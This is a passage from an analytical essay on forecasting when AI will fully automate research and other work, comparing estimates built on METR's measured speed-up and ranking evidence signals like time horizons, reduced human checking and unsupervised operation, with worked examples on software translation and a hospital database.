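| Method | Role of uplift | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Symptom | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | None directly | Late 2027 |
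| Extend AI's recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | Cause of the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | Both | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because it uses the acceleration twice, as a sign of better AI and as a cause of further progress. Simulations that reach an acceleration of 1.7 by November usually have AI with better research taste, typically equal to a median researcher's, and that AI then accelerates research further. The date gets later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May.

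A forecaster can legitimately count a single fact twice, because it can both show that AI is more capable and make AI improve faster. But any error in the estimate then counts twice too. METR thinks overall progress could be only 1.3 times as fast as before, and it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

The 1.7 figure was also a big surprise. Even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. A forecaster should consider whether a measurement this unexpected is wrong. Suppose METR would report such an acceleration 80% of the time if it were real, and 20% of the time if the true figure were much smaller. With these invented chances, METR's report should raise a 4% belief to only 14%. A forecaster who already distrusted the model could reasonably end up much higher.

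All four methods rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so they aren't independent, and their agreement only modestly supports a date around 2027. Unassisted success rates from Anthropic, measured on randomly chosen tasks, would add much more evidence.

### Why forecasters disagree

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to think it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated. The reason given is that AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster.

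Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI fully automates AI research and then improves faster and faster until it is superintelligent, only moderately more likely. This requires a three-stage loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first stage looks much stronger than before. The second also looks stronger, because extra labour has already sped up progress without computing power holding it back, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. The third looks slightly stronger.

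Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before becoming more sceptical. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much of this computing power as the trend predicted, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift.

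Tadepalli also doubts that researchers work anything like 12 times as fast, a figure that comes from informal polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. In these calculations, making everyone seven times as fast is worth having 49 times as many people, because a larger team can't divide up its work perfectly. By the same reasoning, the OpenAI staff who would give up 40% of their colleagues are working about 1.3 times as fast, rather than the 1.7 times you would get by treating speed and headcount as equivalent.

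At that uplift, AI labour alone would make progress only about 1.1 times as fast. AI labour and the extra experiments together would make it roughly 1.4 times as fast, close to the low end of what METR considers plausible. Tadepalli expects Anthropic's true uplift to be only slightly higher.

Davidson's partial answer is that if progress really has sped up, something must have caused it. Someone who doubts that AI labour did should be more willing to believe that research effort now produces better AI more easily. The argument works less well if the cause is extra computing power for experiments, which is another input the company has to buy. Extra computing power would bring autonomy closer for now, but a company can't keep doubling its experiments relative to the trend indefinitely.

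In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) puts more weight on how often agents succeed at real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmark horizons. He also estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. At its current strength, an improvement of 10 points would lead to roughly 1 or 2 more, then a fraction of a point, for a total of about 11 to 12.5. That would still speed up progress a little. But Naam wrote this before METR's assessment, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

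These disagreements matter more for AI research than for other work. Tadepalli notes that METR's assessment can't show whether AI that automates research will then master jobs for which there is little data. Anyone forecasting autonomy in law or medicine needs evidence from those fields as well.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have been too cautious and too bold, sometimes within the same year.

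In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

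The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. By April, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Then in November, the whole group came to expect automated researchers in 2027 because of METR's estimate of the research speed-up. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research were therefore a major reason for moving the forecasts later, and then for moving them much earlier.

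In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

METR's November measurement was much closer to the January forecast than to this new guess, but it came from different tasks, so it isn't a fair test of either. Even so, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was arguably too uncertain to justify quadrupling the forecast.

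These misses suggest using wide ranges and changing them less after any single result, though they don't show that forecasters are biased in one direction. Tadepalli complains that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". Writing down the likelihood ratio for a disappointing result before seeing the data would help reduce this asymmetry.

### Ranking the signals

For a given kind of work, the most useful signals are those that include the failures a supervisor would normally catch. This table goes from the weakest to the strongest:

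| Signal | Why it may look too good | Why it may look too bad |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | People overestimate it, or count tasks they barely needed | Checking is slow, or people withhold the work that suits AI best |
| Share of work done by AI | People repair the work, or keep the hardest part | Rules or habits stop people from delegating |
| 50% time horizon | The tasks are tidier than real work, and half of attempts fail | The longest tasks are too easy to show the AI's limit |
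| Time horizon at 80% or above | The curve extends beyond the data | Some tasks are impossible or wrongly scored |
| Falling human checking | People are complacent or overwhelmed | The law requires checks that nobody needs |
| Unassisted success on unselected work | The sample is too small to include rare, serious failures | People step in when the AI would have succeeded |
| Unsupervised operation where someone bears the cost of failure | The record is short, or the conditions are easy | Nobody has a strong reason to remove the supervisor |

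A productivity gain from AI may deserve more weight when it is very large, because a person who directs twenty people's worth of work has little time to correct it. It deserves less weight when the estimate comes from a survey. Controlled trials can also mislead, as METR found when developers in its study held back the work that AI would speed up most.

Time horizons rank higher because they are measured without anyone helping the agent, but METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent with a longer horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways. If it used to need ten six-minute interventions and now needs five twelve-minute ones, its supervisor still spends an hour helping it.

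A long horizon at a high success rate would be much stronger evidence. Cotra suggests that few projects are really single year-long tasks, and that most large software projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks. Agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no wider context might itself take two months. The agents would also need to be very reliable. If each project had ten such pieces and an agent succeeded at each piece 80% of the time, with no way to detect and redo failures, it would finish only about 11% of projects.

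A decline in human checking of the AI's work is the hardest signal to weigh. If a company stopped checking because it had measured the AI's errors on a random sample and found very few, the decline would be nearly as good as a direct test. If the staff couldn't keep up with the checking, the decline might deserve no weight.

Unsupervised operation is the strongest signal only if whoever runs the AI bears the consequences of its mistakes. A company that sends thousands of AI-written marketing emails without checking them provides little evidence, since the mistakes mostly affect the recipients. An insurer that charges a modest premium to cover the damage has at least tried to estimate the failure rate. Even then, the evidence applies only to similar conditions. Waymo's record on city streets, for example, was a poor guide to how its cars would handle construction zones on freeways.

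### Work with cheap checking

When a team translates a program that already has thorough tests, as Bun did, uplift is unusually informative because checking takes little human time. If a person needs one minute to review the result of a one-hour job and redoes every failure by hand, an uplift of 30 is possible only if the AI fails less than 2% of the time.

A small direct test can also provide strong evidence. Suppose a company would let AI work alone if its work passed the company's checks on 90% of jobs, since the checks would catch the rest. The company tries the AI on 20 randomly chosen jobs, and it succeeds at 18. That result is nearly 1,600 times as likely if the AI's true success rate is 90% as if it is 50%.

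The forecaster should then worry mainly about the tests. People could count the faults that the tests missed in a random sample of the accepted translations. They should also check whether future jobs resemble the sample. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* notes that AI can work through some software piece by piece, but that this is substantially harder for programs that depend on clever algorithms or run across many computers. Success with ordinary programs would therefore be weaker evidence about these harder ones.

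### Work with costly, rare failures

Suppose an AI makes changes to a hospital's live patient database, and the hospital would accept one harmful change in 10,000. The hospital wants to know whether the AI is that safe or causes harm ten times as often. It initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is safe enough.

Productivity uplift is almost worthless for forecasting full autonomy. Two AIs that are both right at least 99.9% of the time would save staff practically the same amount of time, even if one fails much more often than the other. An 80% time horizon, the length of task an AI completes with 80% reliability, wouldn't distinguish them either. A decline in human checking could be a warning sign, since people tend to become less vigilant when failures are this rare.

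Even unassisted success takes a long time to become strong evidence. The safer AI would have a 98% chance of making 200 changes without harm, and the more dangerous one would have an 82% chance. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, which raises the hospital's belief that it has the safer AI from 30% to 34%. To get a ratio of 5, the hospital would need to see about 1,800 changes without harm, which would take roughly eight months at 50 changes a week. A single harmful change among the 1,800 would reduce the ratio to about 0.5 and the hospital's belief to 18%.

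The hospital could learn faster by running the AI on a copy of the database, where mistakes would hurt nobody. If it had five years of past requests, it could replay about 13,000 changes and compare the results with what its staff did. If none of the AI's changes were harmful, that would practically rule out the more dangerous AI, provided reviewers could recognise every harmful change and future requests resembled the old ones. The replay wouldn't show how the AI would handle a new type of record or a failing server, so the hospital would still have good reason to begin with changes it could quickly reverse.
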